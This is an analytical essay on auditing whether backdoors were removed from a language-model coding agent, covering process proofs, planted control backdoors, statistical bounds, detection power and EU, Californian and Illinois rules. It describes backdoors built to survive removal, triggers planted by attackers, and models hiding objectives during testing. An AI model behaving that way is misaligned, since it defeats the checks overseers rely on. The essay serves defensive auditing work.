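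Random testing also does little to rule out a rare trigger. If 1 input in 100 million contains the trigger, 3,000 random tests have a 0.00003 probability of including it. The auditor would need about 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to 1 in 100 million. Proving those tests at 131 seconds each would take one graphics processor more than 1,200 years.

Even that wouldn't protect a customer under attack. The bound covers only accidental activation on inputs from the source that the auditor sampled, such as ordinary user requests. An attacker who puts the marker string in a customer's project decides when the trigger appears, however rare it is elsewhere.

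An auditor who suspects certain types of trigger can sample requests of those types directly. If the auditor draws 3,000 requests in French and all the answers are clean, the bound of 0.1% applies to requests in French, however rare they are among all requests. Testing ten categories gives ten chances for a misleading result, so to be 95% confident in all ten bounds together, the auditor can hold each to a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the bounds to 0.18%. A category such as "files containing an unknown marker string" is still too broad, because random strings will almost never match the attacker's.

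The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor writes 30 requests and makes 100 small variations of each, all the variations of one request may succeed or fail together. The 3,000 tests would then count as only 30, and the bound would be 9.5%.

Repeated testing weakens the bound as well. A model that misbehaves on exactly 0.1% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If the developer makes changes that don't fix the problem and submits the model ten times, the model has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The test report should therefore give the number of failed attempts.

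### Planted controls

Finding no backdoor in W1 doesn't show how well P removes backdoors, because W1 may never have had one. The auditor measures that with planted controls, the known backdoors in the copies of W0. Because the auditor knows each trigger, they can test directly whether it still works after P.

The idea has a long history in outsourced computing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions projects that mixed tasks with known answers into volunteers' work to reduce errors. It also describes vTune, a system that plants backdoors in a customer's training data and looks for them afterwards. If the backdoors are missing, the cloud provider never trained the model on those data. Unlike vTune's backdoors, the controls here are supposed to disappear.

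Suppose P removes all of 60 planted controls. If its true removal rate for that class of backdoor were r, this would happen with probability r^60. Setting r^60 to 0.05 gives

r = 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.951.

The auditor can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that P removes at least 95.1% of backdoors of that class. The bound falls quickly if some controls survive. With 52 of 60 removed, the measured rate is 87%, but the lower bound is about 77%.

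These bounds assume that the controls are drawn independently from the class and that any unknown backdoor is drawn from it too. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. If the 60 controls consist of six types with ten backdoors each, and all the backdoors of a type disappear or survive together, the auditor has only six independent results and the lower bound is 61%.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues give reason to expect such patterns. The figure of 52 out of 60 comes from their test in which the defender knew one of the triggers. Many of those 60 backdoors shared a model, and the survivors clustered around certain triggers, so the 77% bound would be too optimistic for that experiment.

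The auditor should put each control in its own copy, because backdoors in the same model can affect each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that they reinforce one another, although it could also happen that one is removed and the other survives. Since W0 may already contain an unknown backdoor, even a copy with one control may contain two backdoors. This could make the controls slightly harder to remove, but it isn't a flaw in the method, because W0 is the model that P has to clean.

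Making the controls resemble the real threat is harder. An auditor can plant a backdoor in an afternoon by fine-tuning a copy of the model, but a supplier can spend months training one into the model and testing it against procedures like P. The auditor should therefore include controls hardened against P and report the removal rate for those controls separately.

Process proofs are especially useful here because they let the auditor check that the developer ran P the same way on W0 as on the copies. Otherwise, a developer could run P for 3,000 steps on the copies, where the auditor will measure its effect, and for only 300 steps on W0. The auditor can check that all 61 proofs contain the same hash of the program and the same commitment to D. The proofs should differ only in the commitments to the starting and finished weights and in the seeds, which the formula in step 3 determines. If P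 still works differently on W0, the cause must be the models, the backdoors or the seeds.

The figures from Akgül and colleagues imply that proving a run of 3,000 steps takes 14 to 26 hours. Proving 61 runs would therefore take between five and ten weeks on one machine, though several machines could share the work. If the auditor is allowed to see D, it can run P on the controls itself, and the developer needs to prove only the run on W0.

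Spot checks are another option. In AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues' system, the developer divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and commits to the model's state at the edges of every block. Afterwards, the auditor picks blocks at random, and a small protected machine recomputes them. This is enough to catch a developer who skipped much of P. If half the blocks are false, the chance that seven checks find none of them is 1 in 128. Like other random replays, spot checks are much less likely to catch a few false steps.

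### Calculating the chance that a backdoor remains

The auditor can now put the parts together. The calculation has four inputs:

- b is the probability that W0 contains a backdoor
- r is P's removal rate for such backdoors
- d is the detection power of the tests on W1
- s is the probability that the developer skipped P.

If there is a chance that the developer skipped P, the effective removal rate is R = r(1 − s). Before testing, the probability that W1 has a backdoor is b(1 − R). The tests miss such a backdoor with probability 1 − d. If they never raise a false alarm, the probability that a backdoor remains after clean tests is

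b(1 − R)(1 − d) / (1 − b(1 − R)d).

The denominator is the probability that the tests come back clean, whether or not there is a backdoor.

Suppose 5% of 100,000 products start with a backdoor. If every developer runs a procedure with a removal rate of 0.87, 4,350 of the 5,000 backdoors are removed and 650 remain. Tests with a detection power of 0.5 catch 325 of these. The other 325 are among the 99,675 products that pass, so 0.33% of the products that pass still have a backdoor.

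All the inputs here are illustrative. The removal rate of 0.87 comes from the 52 of 60 cases above, in which the defender already knew one of the triggers. The detection power of 0.5 is close to what an AI agent achieved with good tools in *AuditBench*, where most of the hidden behaviours were not backdoors. The values of b and s are invented.

| Removal rate r | Detection power d | Probability s that P was skipped | Chance that a backdoor remains |
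|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 (proved) | 0.33% |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55% |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 (proved) | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4% |

If the procedure is effective and the auditor distrusts the developer, the proof reduces the chance that a backdoor remains from 2.3% to 0.33%. If the auditor already thinks the developer probably ran the procedure, the chance falls only from 0.55% to 0.33%. If the procedure and the tests are both weak, the chance stays near the original 5% even when the developer has proved everything.

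Spot checks can reduce the chance that a backdoor remains nearly as much as a full proof when the only concern is that the developer skipped P. If the auditor starts with s = 0.1 and assumes that a developer who skips P falsifies at least half the blocks, seven clean checks bring s below 0.001. That chance then rounds to 0.33%, as it does with a full proof.

The result is almost proportional to b, which has to be judged from knowledge of the supplier because no test or proof can establish it. With b = 50% instead of 5%, the chance in the first row rises from 0.33% to 3.4%. The result also changes with r, which is uncertain. Using the lower bound of 77% gives 0.58%, and using the bound of 95.1% from 60 successful controls gives 0.12%.

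The value of s must be the probability that the developer skipped P *if the model has a backdoor*, which can be much higher than the average across all developers. Suppose only 10% of developers skip P, but everyone who planted a backdoor does. For those backdoors, s is 1, and the chance that one remains after clean tests is 2.6% instead of 0.55%.

The formula also assumes that b, r and d all describe the same class of backdoor. An auditor can't multiply a removal rate for backdoors triggered by short phrases by a detection power for backdoors triggered by requests in French. If W0 might contain several classes, the auditor should calculate the risk for each one with its own values of b, r and d.

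### Backdoors that are hard to remove and hard to detect

Using a single value of d also assumes that tests detect the backdoors that survive P as easily as they detect backdoors in general, but the survivors are likely to be harder to find.

Suppose 90% of backdoors are easy, with a removal rate of 0.95 and a detection power of 0.55. The other 10% are hard, with a removal rate of 0.15 and a detection power of 0.05. The averages are again 0.87 and 0.5. P removes most of the easy backdoors, so 65% of the survivors are hard. Tests therefore detect only 22% of survivors instead of 50%, and the chance that a backdoor remains is 0.51% instead of 0.33%.

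An attacker who knows about both types would always choose the hard one. The chance is then 4.0%, even though the developer has proved that it ran P, the tests were clean and the average rates are correct.

P can also make a surviving backdoor harder to detect by weakening it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor in one of the coding agents studied by Zhan and colleagues still worked 7% of the time. An auditor who tried the right trigger once would miss the backdoor 93% of the time, and would have to try it 42 times for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Trying 3,000 strings once each may therefore be less effective than trying 70 strings about 42 times each, if the auditor has good reason to think the trigger is among the 70.

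The auditor can reduce this error by measuring detection power on controls that have survived P, with testers who don't know the triggers. Very few controls may survive, and if P removed all 60, the auditor would have to create survivors by hardening the controls or running P for fewer steps. Those survivors may not resemble the ones a real attacker would leave, so the auditor should also calculate the result for a much lower detection power. For example, if r = 0.87 and the tests never detect a survivor, the chance that a backdoor remains is 0.65%, about twice the figure in the table.

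## Could auditors and regulators accept the proof as evidence?

An auditor who has followed the protocol has a valid proof, a set of test results and an estimate of the remaining risk. Whether a regulator can use them depends on what the law requires of the developer. Some rules require the developer to follow a procedure, some require it to achieve a result, and some require it only to document and publish what it does. A process proof is direct evidence only that the developer followed a procedure.

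### What the rules ask for

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that banks use to assess loan applicants. It calls for technical measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", the Act's term for attacks on pre-trained components. A base model with a planted backdoor fits that description, though the provision does not name backdoors. The Act requires these measures only "where appropriate".

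A proof that the developer ran a removal procedure would be good evidence that it took a measure against backdoors, but Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act also requires the system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities. The proof would not establish that resilience, because a developer could produce a valid proof for a procedure that removes nothing. The article sets no removal rate or test standard for deciding how much resilience is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

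The resilience requirement also seems not to cover a developer that plants a backdoor in its own product, because the developer is not a third party. In other respects, the requirement covers more than a process proof does. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, an analysis of the original proposal, concludes that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. For a product like the coding agent, that would include the harness.

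Developers are still waiting for detailed specifications. The scope of the draft European standard *prEN 18282*, as published by iTeh Standards, repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5). The start date for the duties has also moved to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 55 covers a different group, the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and has applied since August 2025. The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models, document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and keep the models secure. A process proof could document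 one mitigation, but it could not replace the adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter concerns only this group. Those that don't follow the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could include a process proof.

California's SB 53 mostly requires documentation. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists developers' main duties, which are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state and report critical safety incidents. But under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a large developer also faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't comply with its own framework. If the developer commits in its framework to running P on every base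 model, it has to do so, and a process proof would show that it did. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor also assesses internal controls and identifies material deviations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*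 (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

A process proof would suit this kind of audit well. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The auditor could take a zero-knowledge proof away and check it elsewhere. The developer must also publish the audit report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, but it could publish the proof unredacted because the proof reveals nothing about the weights. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise.

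| Rule | What it mainly requires | What a process proof would show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Measures against poisoning, and an appropriate level of resilience | That the developer took one measure, but not that the system is resilient |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation, documented adversarial testing, and mitigation of systemic risks | That the developer applied one mitigation |
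| California SB 53 | Published documents, and compliance with the developer's own framework | That the developer ran P, if its framework promises P |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same kind of documents, plus an annual audit of compliance from 2028 | The same, in a form the auditor can check independently |

Most companies that clean up a downloaded model will never face the Illinois audit. It applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million and whose models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer in the running example is more likely to need the proof because a customer asks for it in a contract.

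### Can behavioural tests support a claim of absence?

None of these laws explicitly requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden behaviour, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that many such rules presuppose this proof. For instance, a transparency report about catastrophic risk means little unless the developer can tell whether its model would try to escape the developer's control.

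Suppose one model has a hidden objective and conceals it during testing, while another never had one. If both give the same answers on every test, the results can't help an auditor tell them apart. The same problem arises with a backdoored model when the testers don't have the trigger. The tests then have no power to detect the backdoor, so clean results don't lower the estimated risk that it survived the removal procedure.

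The argument is weaker when testers have some chance of provoking the behaviour. The AI agent in *AuditBench* found the hidden behaviour in more than a third of its runs through ordinary chat, so a clean result from that agent would be some evidence of absence, though weak. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are enough for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or meets a limit on bias. They also say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

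To show how widespread the problem is, they compiled an inventory of 21 items. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and other instruments that appeared after 2019. The other four, which include a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' own safety frameworks, are there for comparison. For each item, they compared the model access that the accepted evidence requires with the access outside evaluators normally get. They marked an item green if evaluators can already check the claims, amber if special access arrangements could partly close the gap, and red if evaluators lack the access they would need. Sixteen items are amber and three are red. Only Singapore's testing framework is partly green, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

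The inventory's colours depend heavily on judgement. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access code, yet Article 55 is amber and SB 53 is red. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 items against the original legal texts. They also state that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the penalty section of the Californian code contradicts this. The inventory supports the claim that regulators rely on tests and documents better than it supports the claim that the laws demand proof of absence.

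Their remedy has a legal part and a technical part. Lawmakers should state what tests can establish, and should set different standards of evidence for measurable capabilities and for the absence of hidden properties. Evaluators who already test models before release should also get evidence from inside the models. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which the developer makes a testable claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and supports it in three ways:

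- A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, has to recognise the relevant prompts. It must score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- An experiment that changes the activity of chosen components has to reduce the refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the relevant structure appeared during that training.

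The evaluator repeats all of this on secure hardware within a fixed computing budget and publishes the outcome whether or not it supports the claim. Seth and Sankarapu consider the probes and smaller versions of the component experiments feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Producing the full set of evidence for the largest models is not yet feasible.

A process proof would strengthen the before-and-after comparison, because the evaluator would know that the stated training turned one model into the other. But the pilot accepts only claims that can be decided with a held-out test set, so it would not certify that a model has no backdoor. Probes may not help much either. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms, but the models were giving deceptive responses at the time. Without its trigger, a backdoor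 may produce no unusual activity for a probe to detect.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as compliance evidence

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) addresses the conflict between regulators, who want transparency, and companies, which don't want to reveal their models or data. Its framework, ZKMLOps, organises zero-knowledge proofs into a repeatable audit. In the paper's example, a bank proves to an auditing company that a credit score came from the approved model and approved input data.

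The bank first commits to a bundle of the weights, the compiled program and any lookup tables. It also documents the audit's purpose, the proof system it chose and the weaknesses it accepted.

Scaramuzza and colleagues don't treat a valid proof as a compliance certificate. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor still has to check where the approved inputs came from, whether the bank deployed the model it committed to, and whether the statement in the proof matches the property the regulator cares about. For backdoor removal, the last check is the hardest because the proof is about the run of P, while the regulator presumably cares about what W1 will do.

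The Volkswagen emissions scandal has been cited as an example of why audits need better evidence. Volkswagen's software recognised official test conditions and reduced emissions only then. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that the approved software produced the test results would have been valid but would not have stopped the cheating. The software behaved much like a backdoored model, with the test conditions as the trigger for good behaviour.

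Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested nothing close to a coding agent. Their largest model had 3.5 million parameters, and they tested only proofs of a model's answers, not of its training. Proving one answer took about 7.8 seconds for image classifiers of very different sizes because the software padded them all to the same size, so the result doesn't show how the time would grow for larger models. The researchers make a good case for using full proofs in occasional audits, where an auditor may want to check the same evidence again months later. Auditing a removal procedure that a developer runs once per release fits that description.

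A proof kept as evidence for years could become forgeable, because many proof systems, including the one in the bank example, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. A third party should timestamp the proof when the developer produces it, so that nobody can pass off a later forgery as the original. The developer should also register an ordinary hash of the weights, because somebody with a quantum computer could make some kinds of commitment appear to match different weights.

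### Reporting findings without giving an opinion

Financial auditors already write a type of report that suits a process proof. Under the international standard ISRS 4400, an auditor and a client agree on a list of procedures. The auditor carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For example, a lender might ask an auditor to compare 50 invoices with delivery records. If two don't match, the auditor reports that, and the lender decides what it means for the loan.

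ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance engagements, requires the auditor to reach a conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion, such as that a company has complied with a set of rules in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports finding no sign of a material breach.

An agreed-procedures report on the running example could list these steps:

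1. Compute the commitment to W0 from the public weights and compare it with the one in the proof.
2. Compare the description of P with the version registered before the run.
3. Derive the seed from the public random value and compare it with the one in the proof.
4. Run the verification program on the proof.
5. Compare the hash of the delivered weights with the registered hash of W1.

Each step has a definite result, and two competent auditors should get the same one without having to judge whether P works. The client has to accept that the procedures suit its purpose, which creates a risk if the client is the developer, because a developer could choose a useless P and get an accurate report that it ran. The customer or regulator who will rely on the report should therefore help choose the procedures.

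An auditor should not add a limited-assurance conclusion, such as "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the model contains a backdoor", unless somebody has measured what share of backdoored models the auditor's tests detect. If the tests detect only 10%, the auditor would write the same sentence about the other 90%.

The Illinois audit requires more than an agreed-upon procedures report, because the auditor has to judge whether the developer substantially complied. But this is a judgement about the developer's conduct, so an auditor can make it without claiming to know whether W1 has a backdoor.

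### Releasing a product on process data

Regulators sometimes accept process data in place of a test of the finished product. Manufacturers of injectable drugs have to ensure that no vial contains living microbes, but they can't test every vial because the test uses up the contents. Testing a sample can easily miss rare contamination. If 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated, a sample of 20 will contain no contaminated vials 82% of the time.

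European and American regulators therefore allow parametric release, in which the manufacturer releases a batch on the records of the sterilisation run, without a final sterility test. The rules are in Annex 17 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice and, for steam sterilisation, in guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2010. The main conditions are roughly as follows:

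- The manufacturer sterilises the product in its final sealed container. The EU allows steam, dry heat or ionising radiation.
- It has validated the process, typically with bacterial spores that are unusually hard to kill.
- It monitors the microbes present on the product before sterilisation.
- It sets limits for critical measurements such as temperature and time, and the regulator approves the arrangement in advance.
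- Every load has to stay within those limits. If one doesn't, the manufacturer can't rescue it with a clean sterility test.

A process proof could be the equivalent of the sterilisation record, and it would be harder to falsify than a temperature log. Planted controls would be the equivalent of the spores. Could a model then be released on the proof alone, once P has passed validation?

One reason is that heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. Suppose every two minutes of steam kills 90% of the spores. A million spores fall to about one after 12 minutes, and after 24 minutes the chance that any survive is about one in a million, which is the usual target. The manufacturer can confirm this without sterilising millions of vials, by measuring the survivors after short exposures and extrapolating. Researchers know of no such law for backdoors, and doubling the fine-tuning may leave the same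 ones in place. To show by counting alone that P fails less than once in a million times, an auditor would have to see it remove about three million planted backdoors without a failure.

Another difference is that a supplier who knows P can design a backdoor to survive it. Bacteria can evolve resistance, but they don't deliberately design themselves to survive a factory's approved cycle.

There is also no agreed hardest backdoor. A type that resists one removal procedure may be easy for another to remove, and researchers keep inventing new types. In steam sterilization, by contrast, microbiologists know from long experience which spores best resist steam, so a cycle that kills those spores should also kill the less resistant microbes that normally get into a product. Even then, the validation covers only a class of threats, since prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt–Jakob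 disease, can survive standard steam cycles.

The other conditions are also hard to meet. An auditor can't count the backdoors in W0 the way a manufacturer can count the microbes on its product before sterilisation. A customer may also change W1 by fine-tuning it the day after buying it, whereas a sealed vial stays sterile until somebody opens it.

The comparison with steam sterilization works best for a data poisoner who knew nothing about P and used a well-studied type of trigger. An auditor could then choose controls that resemble the likely backdoors, much as a microbiologist chooses spores. The auditor should still keep testing W1, because backdoor removal has so far proved far less reliable than steam sterilization.

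### Process evidence and product evidence

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how much a good development process shows about a product's safety. Aviation authorities accept software largely on evidence of how its developers worked. DO-178C, the standard they use, sets objectives for planning, reviews and testing, and the most critical software must meet the most objectives. John McDermid, in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), objected that there was little evidence linking the processes that safety standards prescribe to the failure rates they are supposed to achieve. He wanted developers to provide direct evidence about the software.

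Defenders of process evidence can reply that tests of the product don't go far enough either. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). For the most critical aircraft functions, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. An auditor who samples inputs to find a rare trigger has the same problem.

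A process proof removes one common doubt about process evidence, which is whether the developer did what its paperwork describes. It does not answer McDermid's objection, because the auditor still needs evidence that running P leads to fewer backdoors.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council committee, says that developers should make explicit claims about their software and support them with evidence, and that following a process is not enough. But it recognises that their case also has to rely on the process, for instance to show that the software in use is the same software that was analysed or tested. A process proof is well suited to that supporting role, because it ties the test results and the removal rate to one particular set of weights.

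### What an auditor could sign

An acceptable statement for the running example might read:

> We checked a proof that the developer ran removal procedure P, version 3, on the base model identified below, and that this run produced the finished model identified below. The proof was valid. The seed came from a public source after the developer had registered its data and settings. The register shows no earlier attempts. We read the training data and found no examples containing the behaviours listed in Annex A. We planted 60 backdoors, each triggered by a short phrase, in separate copies of the base model, and P disabled all 60. We also sent the finished model 3,000 randomly drawn requests in French, and none led to a forbidden command. We did not test backdoors designed to survive P or backdoors with other kinds of trigger. We give no opinion on whether the finished model contains a backdoor.

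The statement gives counts instead of conclusions. Readers can work out that 60 successes support a removal rate of at least 95.1% for similar backdoors, and judge how similar the real threat is likely to be. The statement also leaves out the tiny chance of a forged proof, which readers could mistake for the chance that a backdoor remains.

An auditor should refuse to sign this:

> Independent cryptographic verification has confirmed that this model is free of backdoors.

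The claim "the developer has proved the removal of backdoors from this model" is wrong in a way that is easy to overlook. The developer proved only that it ran a removal procedure. No cryptographic check confirmed that the procedure succeeded.

Wording like this could also have legal consequences. Illinois prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer would find it harder to rely on that exception if its auditor had explained in writing what the proof doesn't establish. The rule wouldn't cover every backdoor, since Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. General laws against deceptive advertising are more likely to apply to statements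 about an ordinary coding agent.

How much an auditor or regulator should require depends on how they want to use the proof. They could accept it as evidence that the developer ran P if the five agreed procedures listed above turn up no problem. A third party should also have registered the data and tests before the run and published every attempt, and somebody independent should have read the settings and inspected the training data. The auditor also needs to have examined the verification program or rely on somebody who has.

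To count the proof as evidence that P removed a certain class of backdoor, they should also require:

- a written definition of the class, including the triggers and the forbidden behaviours
- a removal rate that somebody other than the developer measured on similar models, with the same version of P
- separate results for backdoors designed to survive P, if the supplier or the developer is a suspect
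- tests of W1 with a known detection power for the same class
- an expiry date, and a new assessment whenever somebody changes the weights or publishes an attack that defeats P.

Drug regulators accept a sterilisation record in place of tests. To accept the proof in the same way, an auditor or regulator would need a theorem that P removes backdoors, or evidence that it does so about as reliably as steam sterilises. The defences by Goldwasser and colleagues for simple prediction tasks could qualify if the auditor confirms that their assumptions hold. No known removal procedure for coding agents comes close to this standard, so regulators should keep requiring tests for them, however strong the proof is.
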